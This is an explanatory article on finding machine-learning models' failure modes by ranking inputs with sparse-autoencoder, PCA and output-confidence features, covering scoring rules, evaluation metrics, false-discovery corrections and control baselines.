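# Learned Feature Bases for Locating Failure Modes in Machine Learning Models

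## Errors, failure modes and feature bases

A trained machine learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through several layers of intermediate numbers. These numbers hold more detail than the answer, and researchers have tried to use them to find out where a model goes wrong. A common approach is to rewrite the numbers as a fixed set of features, learned from data, and look for features that tend to be present when the answer is wrong. Researchers can use these features to rank inputs by how likely an error is, or to describe the kinds of input the model handles badly. Cruder features might do either job just as well, so researchers need to test against them before attributing a good result to the learning.

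Suppose an image classifier correctly names the animal in 90% of photographs. Its owner has 10,000 new, unlabelled photographs and can pay someone to check 300. Checking 300 at random would find about 30 of the roughly 1,000 mistakes. The owner would find many more by starting at the top of a list that ranks the photographs by how likely the classifier is to be wrong.

### Errors and failure modes

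An error is a single input on which the model's answer is wrong. The error indicator e(x) equals 1 if the model's answer for input x differs from the correct label, and 0 otherwise. The owner can't compute e(x) for the new photographs without their correct labels, but can compute an error score s(x), which is higher where an error seems more likely, and sort the photographs by it to produce the list.

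A failure mode is a group of inputs that a person can describe, such as dogs in snow, and on which the model errs more often than it does overall. Much of the literature calls this an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the average loss within the slice to exceed the average loss over all inputs by a set margin, and the slice to be as coherent as possible. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) instead count a group if the model's accuracy on it falls short of its accuracy on the whole class by more than a threshold, which they set at 20 percentage points. In *Domino* (2022), slices may overlap, and each should capture a concept that a domain expert would recognise. Failure modes can have medical consequences. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which skin-lesion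 classifiers did noticeably worse on darker skin.

A score can rank errors well without revealing any failure mode. Suppose the owner checks the 300 top-ranked photographs and finds 240 errors, an error rate of 80% against 10% overall. Those errors might include a blurred fox, a cat half out of frame and a goat behind a fence, with no description that fits more than a handful of the 240.

A failure mode can also account for only a small share of a classifier's errors. Suppose the collection includes 60 photographs of dogs in snow and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. The 50% error rate makes this a clear failure mode, but it accounts for only 30 of the about 1,000 errors. Fixing it completely would raise the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 90.3%.

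In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people who looked at a model's errors often failed to identify a group on which it does badly. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe such a group for each set. The model was an object detector, and some sets were random samples of its errors. Such a set would be perfect as the top of a ranking, since every picture in it is an error, but only 35% of the descriptions students wrote from these sets proved correct when the researchers measured the model's accuracy on a new sample of matching images. Descriptions based on sets from two algorithms that group similar errors were correct more often, 49% of the time for PlaneSpot and 73% for the method from *Domino*, though only the latter's lead over random errors was statistically significant.

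According to the same study, an algorithm that searches for errors may pick out the bad cases within a group that the model handles normally. This is a reason to judge a failure mode on the whole group and not just on the examples that suggested it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) also warns that models that do badly on a discovered slice often do not do badly on the complete set of inputs that fit its description.

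### From activations to probabilities

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given input. A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. An image classifier typically computes one activation for the whole image just before the output.

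Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split such a classifier into two steps. Everything up to the last-but-one layer turns the input x into an activation h. A final classification layer turns h into one number per class, the logits ℓ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

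With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

The probabilities are a function of h, so any information they contain about the input is also in h. h can also contain information that the final layer discards. A layer that maps 512 numbers to ten, for example, gives the same probabilities for many different activations. Some of the differences between those activations could separate right answers from wrong ones, but whether they do has to be measured case by case.

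### Principal components

A feature is one number computed from an activation or an output, usually how strongly one direction is present in it. A feature basis is a fixed set of features that describes every input. (The name is loose: in linear algebra a basis has exactly as many directions as the space has dimensions, while some feature bases have many more.)

The simplest choice of basis would be the individual neurons, which are the entries of the activation vector, but they tend to be hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

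Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the neurons with directions that follow the data:

z = Uᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over a sample of inputs, and the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors. The sample varies most along the first column, and each later column follows the direction of greatest remaining variation. The entries of z are the features. Reversing the formula gives ĥ = μ + Uz, which equals the activation h exactly if U has all its columns. With only the first few columns, ĥ leaves out part of h, and this missing part, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction residual.

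PCA ranks directions by variance alone, without using labels or errors, so a direction that matters for errors could rank low.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation with m entries has at most m principal components. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. There would then be too few principal components to have one for each feature. The overlap causes little trouble when only a few features are present at a time.

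A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find such directions. It learns a dictionary, meaning a set of directions that it adds together, a few at a time, to rebuild each activation. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and concentrated their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

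z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The columns of D are the directions of the dictionary, and b and c are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total size of the features and so pushes most of them to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in choosing λ, the weight on this penalty. A high λ leaves few features active but loses information, while a low λ reconstructs the activation well but may make the features harder to interpret.

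The penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks even the features that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid it with the TopK variant. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

Since k fixes the number of active features directly, the loss needs only its first term, ‖h − ĥ‖².

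Learned features are attractive for finding failure modes because each feature might come with a description. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks a text classifier's features by the classifier's error rate on the inputs that activate each one. A user can narrow this to one confusion, such as science stories that the classifier labels as business, and read the texts that activate the top features. This method ranks features, so ranking inputs takes a further step.

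### One activation, two bases

A two-dimensional activation shows the difference. Let h = (−1, 1.73), and suppose the activations in the sample average to (0, 0) and vary most along the horizontal axis. The principal components are then the horizontal and vertical directions, and PCA gives z = (−1, 1.73). Both features are nonzero, and both are needed to reconstruct h. Keeping only the first gives ĥ = (−1, 0), which loses three quarters of the squared length of h.

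The dictionary has three directions of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example. The directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction, with no offsets. The products are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU leaves z = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which is exactly h. TopK with k = 1 gives the same result.

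So the dictionary represents h with one active feature out of three, while PCA needs two components. The example favors the dictionary because h lies exactly along d₂. If d₁ and d₂ are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the same encoder gives z = (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this case from an input with no features. PCA with both components can reconstruct the activation in these cases, but it never separates the three directions.

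### Model errors, dictionary defects and unusual inputs

An SAE can describe a model poorly even when the model works well. Some of the SAE's features may be dead, meaning they never activate. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. They found up to 90% dead features without countermeasures, and 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features with them. Other features may be split, so that one feature of the network is spread over several dictionary entries.

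The sparsity setting can also cause errors. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a toy model with 50 known features. When the SAE's number of active features matched the true number, it learned the features exactly. When it was allowed too few, it blended features that tend to occur together. Good reconstruction can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstructing a dominant first principal component well can hide large errors in the rest of the activation.

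These defects can make an error score less reliable, but they don't make the classifier's answer wrong, since the classifier runs without the SAE. If the feature that would have marked the dogs in snow is dead or blended with something else, the ranking gets worse even though the activation contained the information.

An input can be unusual without causing an error, as when a classifier correctly labels a cat seen through a fish-eye lens. A classifier can also make an error on an ordinary input, such as an everyday photograph of a husky that it labels as a wolf. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treat detecting wrong answers and detecting inputs from outside the training distribution as two related problems. They found that the highest output probability tends to be lower in both cases than for correct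 answers, which makes the two easy to confuse.

Li and colleagues show that detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different tasks. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the picture contains the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. Measuring an input's distance from familiar activations does not reliably solve the problem. When they trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs' activations overlapped heavily with those of cats. A standard distance measure scored a dog as more unusual than a familiar image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector of unfamiliar images is therefore at best an indirect detector of errors, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

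### What a control basis can show

Suppose the owner uses a score built from SAE features to choose 300 photographs to check, and finds 150 errors, five times as many as random checking would find. The SAE may not be the reason. A control basis is a substitute that lacks the property being tested but goes through the same procedure, with the same labelled examples and the same way of turning features into a score. If the control finds as many errors, the property was not needed. Control bases can answer three questions about such a result.

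One question is whether the model's internals provide information that its output does not. The control uses only features of the output, such as the highest probability. If these features also find 150 errors, examining the internals was unnecessary.

Another question is whether learning the directions matters, which can be tested by using a dictionary with random directions as the control. This is a reasonable control because a large set of random directions still preserves much of what the activation contains. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which SAEs with frozen random directions came close to trained ones on several tests of interpretability but fell well behind on a test of causal control. None of those tests involved ranking a model's errors.

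PCA is the usual control for testing whether sparsity matters. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) shows how the answer can depend on the task. At the same number of components, an SAE compressed the model's activations 7.6 times better than PCA did. But when the researchers measured how much of a target effect they could recover by intervening on the model, only one of 15 SAE dictionaries beat PCA at matched sparsity, and changing the random seed alone moved the SAE result by up to 18.4 percentage points. PCA is an imperfect control, though, because its directions are also orthogonal and cannot outnumber the activation's dimensions. A gap between PCA and an SAE may therefore have causes other than sparsity.

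## Turning feature values into a ranking of inputs

A feature basis produces hundreds or thousands of numbers for each input. A scoring rule reduces these to a single error score, s(x), so that the inputs can be sorted. Most scoring rules need some inputs with known correct labels, because the researcher has to learn which features are associated with errors before applying the rule to unlabelled inputs.

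In a language model, a question of 20 tokens has 20 values for each feature, and the researcher has to reduce them to one before ranking the inputs. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, study wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and take the highest value over a stretch of text, such as the question. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, average the values over the last three tokens of the prompt. The choice can affect the ranking. For example, a feature has more chances to reach a high value in a long text, so the maximum can partly reflect length.

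### Scores from a single feature

The simplest rule ranks inputs using the error rate among those on which a feature fires (has a value above zero). Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 labelled inputs wrong, and a feature fires on 50 inputs, 30 of which the model gets wrong. The error rate is 60% where the feature fires and 10% overall. A ranking could put these 50 inputs first, in any order, and the other 950 after them. With many features, the ranking could score each input by the highest error rate among the features that fire on it.

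An error rate based on a few inputs is unreliable. A feature that fires on only two inputs, both errors, has an error rate of 100% and would top the ranking. This may be why the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, which ranks features by error rate for a person to browse, also displays how often each feature fires. Another fix is to add the same number of imaginary inputs to each feature's count, with the overall error rate among them. If the overall rate is 10%, adding 20 inputs adds two errors. The rare feature's rate then drops to 4/22, or 18%, while the rate of a feature with 30 errors on 50 inputs drops from 60% to 32/70, or 46%.

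This rule ignores how strongly a feature fires. Cohen's d takes the strength into account:

d = (mean value on errors − mean value on correct cases) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures the typical spread within the two groups. If the feature in the example is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its means are 0.30 and 0.022, the pooled standard deviation is 0.20, and d is about 1.4. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large. The researcher can use the feature's value as the error score, reversing its sign if d is negative.

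*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists correlations, differences in means and per-feature statistical tests as the usual ways to find SAE features linked to a behaviour. On the same inputs, ranking features by the size of Cohen's d always gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their correlation with e(x).

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used d to study the failures of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it failed on 61 of 300. Of the 24,576 SAE features, the one with the largest d (2.93) fired on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. It fired almost only on sentences in which the object was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences.

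### Measuring a ranking

An owner who can check a fixed number of inputs will mainly want to know the precision, which is the share of those checked inputs that are errors. In the 1,000-input example, the precision for 50 checks is 60%. Lift is the precision divided by the overall error rate. Here it is 6, so the owner finds six times as many errors as with random checks. Lift can never exceed 1 divided by the overall error rate. This limit is 10 here but would be 2 for a model that is wrong half the time, so lifts for different models are hard to compare. The GPT-2 feature has a precision of 93% but a lift of only 4.6, because GPT-2 fails on a fifth of all the sentences.

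Recall is the share of all errors that the checks find, which is 30% in the example. The owner can use it to see how much of the problem remains. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 50% recall with 50 checks, since there are 100 errors.

These measures all change with the budget. With 100 checks, the owner runs out of inputs on which the feature fires after 50 and has to pick the other 50 at random from the remaining 950. Those 950 inputs contain 70 errors, so the extra checks should find about 3.7 of them. Precision falls to 34% and lift to 3.4, while recall rises only from 30% to 34%.

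AUROC does not depend on a budget. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct case, with ties counting as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of an error and a correct case. The feature fires only on the error in 30 × 880 = 26,400 pairs and only on the correct case in 70 × 20 = 1,400. The other 62,200 pairs are ties, so

AUROC = (26,400 + 62,200/2) / 90,000 ≈ 0.64

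This is not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking, even though the feature gives an excellent list of 50 inputs to check. The feature doesn't fire on the other 70 errors, so it can't separate them from most correct cases. For the GPT-2 feature, which fires on a larger share of the errors, the same calculation gives 0.84. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 0.839 for a probe that uses the feature's actual values, so the strength of firing added almost nothing to the score.

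PR-AUC summarises precision at all levels of recall. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by going down the ranking. A random ranking scores about the overall error rate, which is 0.10 here. Using the feature's ranking, the owner finds the first 30% of errors at a precision of 60%, and the rest only after checking every input, at a precision of 10%. The usual step-by-step calculation gives 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

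AUROC and PR-AUC can disagree about which ranking is better. One example is a comparison between the feature and a broad score that places all 100 errors at random positions within the top 500 inputs.

| Measure | Question it answers | Feature | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, 50 checks | What share of the checks find an error? | 60% | 20% |
| Lift, 50 checks | How much better is this than checking at random? | 6 | 2 |
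| Recall, 50 checks | What share of all errors do the checks find? | 30% | 10% |
| AUROC | How often does an error rank above a correct case? | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| PR-AUC | How high is precision, averaged over levels of recall? | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The feature is the better choice for an owner with 50 checks, despite its lower AUROC. With 500 checks, the broad score is better because it leads to all 100 errors, compared with about 63 for the feature. AUROC is useful when the budget is still unknown or for comparing models with different error rates, but it gives equal weight to parts of the ranking that an owner may never check.

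### Combining many features

A logistic probe gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into an estimated probability of error:

s(x) = σ(β₀ + Σ_j β_j z_j), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Here z_j is the value of feature j and β_j is its weight. Training finds the weights that make the observed errors and correct cases as likely as possible. But with thousands of features and only a hundred errors, a probe can fit its training inputs perfectly and still fail on new ones. To reduce this risk, researchers often add an L1 penalty, λ Σ_j |β_j|, which sets most weights to exactly zero.

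The penalty can drastically shorten the list of features. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues trained such probes on 348,160 features, one for each neuron in the feedforward layers of a language model, to separate wrong answers from correct ones. The probes kept between two and nine neurons. Their AUROC on held-out questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, depending on the model and dataset. AUROC would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which excluded borderline cases.

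A short list of features may not be the only good one. If two features are exact copies, the L1 penalty is the same whether one gets a weight of 1 or both get 0.5, so the choice between these weightings is arbitrary. If they are near copies, chance variation in the sample can decide which one stays. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, favours splitting the weight between the two, since 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1².

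Cavus and colleagues found signs of this problem. In one of the models, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron the probe left out. When they refitted the probe on resampled data, the overlap between two lists of selected neurons (the neurons on both, divided by the neurons on either) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. At most a quarter of the neurons chosen with an L1 penalty were also among the top neurons under an L2 penalty. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) describes a remedy that combines the two penalties and keeps only neurons the probe selects in more than 60% of resamples. The instability may do little harm when ranking inputs, because near copies give similar scores, but it is a bigger problem when identifying which features are behind the errors.

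Distance from typical activations is another kind of score. It needs examples of normal behaviour but no examples of errors. The Mahalanobis distance is a standard choice:

s(x) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the typical activations and Σ their covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which typical activations vary little. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also describes two versions for SAE features. One treats the features as independent, which amounts to dividing each feature's squared deviation by its variance and adding up the results. The other counts how many features fire on an input but never fired on the trusted examples. (Other geometric scores use the reconstruction residual left by PCA, or the angles between directions that represent concepts.)

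Rare SAE features can dominate the first version. Suppose a feature equals 1 on one trusted input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.0001, so a single firing adds about 10,000 to the squared distance, while an ordinary feature one standard deviation from its mean adds 1.

A distance score can rank inputs poorly because unusual inputs are not always errors, as the previous section explained. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simple distance score on a ten-class image classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The score measured the distance from each image's activation to the average activation for correctly classified images of the predicted class. Its AUROC was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the classifier's top probability. Adding the distance to a probe that already used the top probability and output entropy lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Gogulapati suggests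 this may be partly because a logistic probe's training objective rewards accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking. The experiment covered only one classifier and one training run, and more refined distances might do better.

### Features that predict errors by luck

A researcher who searches enough features will find some that seem to predict errors even if none of them do. Imagine 10,000 features that have nothing to do with errors, each firing on 50 inputs, with a 10% chance that any given input is an error. The average feature then fires on five errors. The number varies according to the binomial distribution, and the chance of 13 or more is

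P(X ≥ 13) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), summed from k = 13 to 50, ≈ 0.0010

If 10,000 features each fire on 50 inputs and the base error rate is 10%, chance alone would give about ten of them 13 or more errors, which is an error rate of at least 26% and a lift of at least 2.6. There is about an even chance that at least one feature reaches 15 errors, a lift of 3. Searching 12 layers with 10,000 such features each would produce about 120 features with 13 or more errors by chance, and trying several firing thresholds would produce more.

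*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a language model with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the random model and compared every layer's principal components with each sentence's sentiment. Several components correlated with sentiment strongly enough to count as significant in a single test, but the researchers expected these results to disappear after correcting for the number of tests.

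The most direct remedy is to choose the feature on one set of inputs and measure its error rate on another. On 1,000 new inputs, a lucky feature's error rate should fall back to about 10%. Each lucky feature has a 0.1% chance of showing 13 or more errors again, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 1%.

The layer, the firing threshold, the pooling over tokens and the strength of the penalty also have to be chosen using the first set. Gogulapati used one set of images to train the classifier, a second to choose which version to keep, a third to compute the averages, a fourth to fit the probes, a fifth to set thresholds and a sixth for the final test. *H-Neurons* (2025) chose the strength of an L1 penalty partly by the probe's accuracy on a held-out set. A held-out set used this way becomes part of the selection, so an unbiased estimate of accuracy needs another set. Naser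 Moghadasi and Ghaderi seem to have ranked their features on all 300 sentences before cross-validating the probe on the same sentences. If so, their results for probes on selected features are somewhat optimistic.

Related inputs must also stay in the same part of the split. Nourbakhsh and colleagues showed their models each question in up to 12 versions, combining three prompt templates with four answer orders. They split the data by original question, with about 60% for discovery, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. If they had split it by prompt, a probe could have scored well by recognising questions from training. On the test questions, their probes for wrong answers had a mean AUROC of 0.715.

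**Shuffled labels.** A researcher can measure what luck alone would produce by shuffling the error labels. The feature values stay as they are, but the 100 error labels go to randomly chosen inputs. The researcher then repeats the entire search, including any choice of layer or threshold, and records the best result. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a best result at least as good as the real one) / (B + 1)

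With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In the example, the best feature in a shuffle would typically have 14 or 15 errors, so a real feature with 30 errors would stand out clearly, but one with 14 would not. If inputs come in groups, such as versions of one question, the shuffle has to move the labels of a whole group together.

A feature that passes this test is linked to errors, but the link may not depend on anything the model has learned. In the experiment with the random language model, a probe on the model's activations still predicted sentiment better than chance, because random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence. Shuffling the labels can't show that training was unnecessary.

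The Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 10,000 features, the level becomes 0.000005, and a feature that fires on 50 inputs needs at least 17 errors to pass. The feature with 30 errors passes, since the chance of a result that extreme is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The correction also rejects many useful features. A feature with a true error rate of 25% has only about a 10% chance of reaching 17 errors.

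Other corrections are less strict:

- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one test fewer, and so on until one fails. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of even one false discovery.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Guo and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. It sorts the p-values of m tests and finds the last one, in position i, that is no larger than i × q/m, where q is the share the researcher will tolerate. Every feature up to that position counts as a discovery.
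- Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 SAE features at once on texts such as survey answers. His method limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, with k chosen by the researcher.

In the GPT-2 study, 146 of the 24,576 features remained significant after Holm's correction. But when Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, each producing a new set of sentences, the original top feature ranked first in only one run. GPT-2 failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys in every run, so the failure mode was real. Correcting for multiple tests removes features with no link to errors, but it can't single out one feature when many carry the same signal.

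The same correction applies to thresholds. Gogulapati wanted a threshold below which the classifier would be wrong on at most 5% of images, and considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. After a Bonferroni correction, a rule that accepts only correctly classified images in the calibration sample must accept at least 171 of them to support this guarantee, compared with 59 if it were the only rule tested. With a sample of 250 images, neither the distance score nor the probe that included it could meet the 5% target.

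### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs limit false discoveries by giving each feature a synthetic competitor. The researcher generates a copy of every feature without using the labels. The copies have to resemble the originals so closely that swapping any feature with its copy would leave the joint distribution of all the features unchanged. The researcher then trains one probe on the originals and copies together and compares the weight of each feature, β_j, with that of its copy, β̃_j:

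W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

A useful feature should get a larger weight than its copy, so its W should be positive. For a feature that adds nothing to what the other features already reveal about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features have W at or above t. The method selects all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

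(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

For example, if 50 features have W ≥ t and four have W ≤ −t, the ratio is (1 + 4)/50 = 0.1, which meets a target of q = 0.1. If the copies satisfy the swapping condition, the expected share of false discoveries is at most q.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the fourth-layer output of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The labels gave the sentiment, positive or negative, of 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and did not record model errors. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, about 25%. At most 11 features can have had a negative W with a magnitude at least as large as the threshold, because more would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

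The main weakness is that Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which is continuous and extends below zero, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences, but a Gaussian copy of it would almost never be zero. The copies therefore don't satisfy the swapping condition, so the 10% limit on false discoveries is not guaranteed for the real features.

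Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a feature can also go unselected when the sample is too small or another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar reports that the average W of the selected features is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but selecting features by W partly guarantees such a gap. A probe reached 77.4% accuracy, but only on the sentences used to train it, and all the results come from a single random seed.

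Applying the method to model errors would only require replacing the sentiment labels with e(x). But keeping the most active features could then be a mistake, because a rare failure mode such as dogs in snow may show up only in features that seldom activate. Also, because the ratio's numerator is always at least 1, the method selects either no features or at least ten when q = 0.1. If only five features were linked to a model's errors, it would usually find none of them.

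## What the model's output already reveals

A feature that passes these tests is linked to errors, but perhaps only because it reflects the model's confidence. The owner of the image classifier can read that confidence straight from the output probabilities, with no dictionary, probe or labelled errors.

### Scores computed from the output

Researchers commonly use four scores for classifiers. All of them are higher when the model is less certain:

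- One minus the top probability: 1 − p_top
- Margin: 1 − (p_top − p_second), where p_second is the second-highest probability
- Entropy: −Σ_k p_k log p_k
- DeepGini: 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities differ

Suppose a classifier with five animal classes gives photograph A a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for wolf, and gives photograph B 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for each of the other four animals.

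| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | Tie |
| Margin | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 1.23 | B |
| DeepGini | 0.48 | 0.60 | B |

The margin compares the top class only with the second most probable class. Entropy and DeepGini also rise when the model spreads the remaining probability over many classes. With two classes, all four scores depend only on the top probability and always give the same ranking. With more classes the rankings can differ, but often only slightly. In Gogulapati's ten-class experiment, the rank correlation between the top-probability score and entropy was 1.000 to three decimals.

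A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The usual score for an answer of T tokens is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model produced:

s = −(1/T) Σ_i log P(t_i | earlier tokens)

Averaging the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens can hide a single low-probability token, such as a name or a date. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.51, the same as one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, because both products are 0.36.

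Token probabilities also depend on wording, since a model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and computing the entropy from the share of answers in each group. With ten sampled answers, the semantic entropy is zero if all ten agree and 0.61 if seven mean one thing and three mean another.

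### Why internal features need this control

The model computes its output from its activations, so a basis that describes the activations well will probably capture confidence too. A classifier with two classes shows how easily this can happen. Let d be the difference between its two logits, which is a linear function of the last activation h. The top probability is then

p_top = 1/(1 + e^(−|d|))

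so confidence depends only on the size of d. Now suppose an SAE has one feature equal to ReLU(d) and another equal to ReLU(−d), which measure the evidence for each class. Their sum is |d|. A probe that gives both features the same negative weight ranks inputs exactly as the top probability does. Its AUROC may be excellent, but the owner could have had the same list without the SAE.

A linear probe on PCA features can't reproduce this ranking, because the probe's score is linear in h and |d| is not. An SAE might therefore beat PCA at ranking errors merely because its ReLU lets the probe recover the model's confidence. Giving both probes the output scores as extra inputs would remove this advantage.

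The simplest control is a standard score such as entropy. The comparison is slightly unfair because this score needs no training, while a probe on internal features is trained on labelled errors and can learn which answers are more likely to be wrong. For example, Gogulapati's classifier labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, nearly a fifth of its 708 errors. A trained probe could give a higher error score to any answer of "cat" or "dog", but entropy can't because it doesn't depend on which class has the top probability.

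For a stricter control, the researcher puts the logits or probabilities through the same pipeline as the activations, fitting PCA or an SAE to them and then training the same kind of probe on the same labelled examples. If the activations still give a better ranking, the labels alone can't explain the improvement.

This version needs care with language models because their output layer usually turns a few thousand numbers into tens of thousands of logits. A probe on all the logits would therefore generally have access to everything in the last activation. Researchers can restrict the control to a few summaries, such as entropy and the top probability, but the result then depends on how good those summaries are.

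### Testing for added value

The most direct test trains one probe on output features and another on output and internal features together. On held-out inputs, the researcher then measures

gain = AUROC(output + internal) − AUROC(output)

The researcher can check whether the gain could be due to the particular test inputs by resampling them with replacement and recomputing both AUROCs each time. Gogulapati did this 2,000 times. Adding distance to the two confidence scores had lowered AUROC, and the 95% interval for the drop was 0.035 to 0.049. Entropy's AUROC was only 0.0003 higher than the top probability's, and the interval for that difference included zero. These intervals don't cover the variation from retraining the classifier.

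Internal features can have a high AUROC on their own and still add little to output features. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a probe on hidden states (activations) worked better on a task about identifiers in a fixed knowledge base than on multiple-choice questions. Yet adding hidden states to the output features raised AUROC by only 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model on the identifier task, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple choice. The identifier task left little room for improvement. For Qwen, knowing only which identifier was in the question already gave an AUROC of 0.983. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but a gain of 0.0016 would hardly change an owner's list.

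Another test compares inputs on which the model is equally confident. The researcher sorts the inputs into bands by their output score and measures the internal feature's AUROC within each band. A feature that only tracks confidence should score about 0.5. The bands must be narrow, because confidence still varies within a wide band and could produce a higher AUROC by itself.

This test matters most for confident errors, which an owner who sorts by confidence will reach last. Suppose 2,000 of the owner's 10,000 photographs have a top probability of at least 0.99, and the classifier gets 20 of these wrong. An internal feature fires on 40 of the 2,000, including ten of the errors. The error rate is 25% where the feature fires and 1% across the band, so the feature is very useful within the band. But those ten are only 1% of the classifier's 1,000 errors, and moving them to the top of the list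 would raise the overall AUROC by at most 0.01. A researcher who looked only at overall AUROC might dismiss the feature, even though it finds errors the owner would otherwise reach only after checking 8,000 other photographs.

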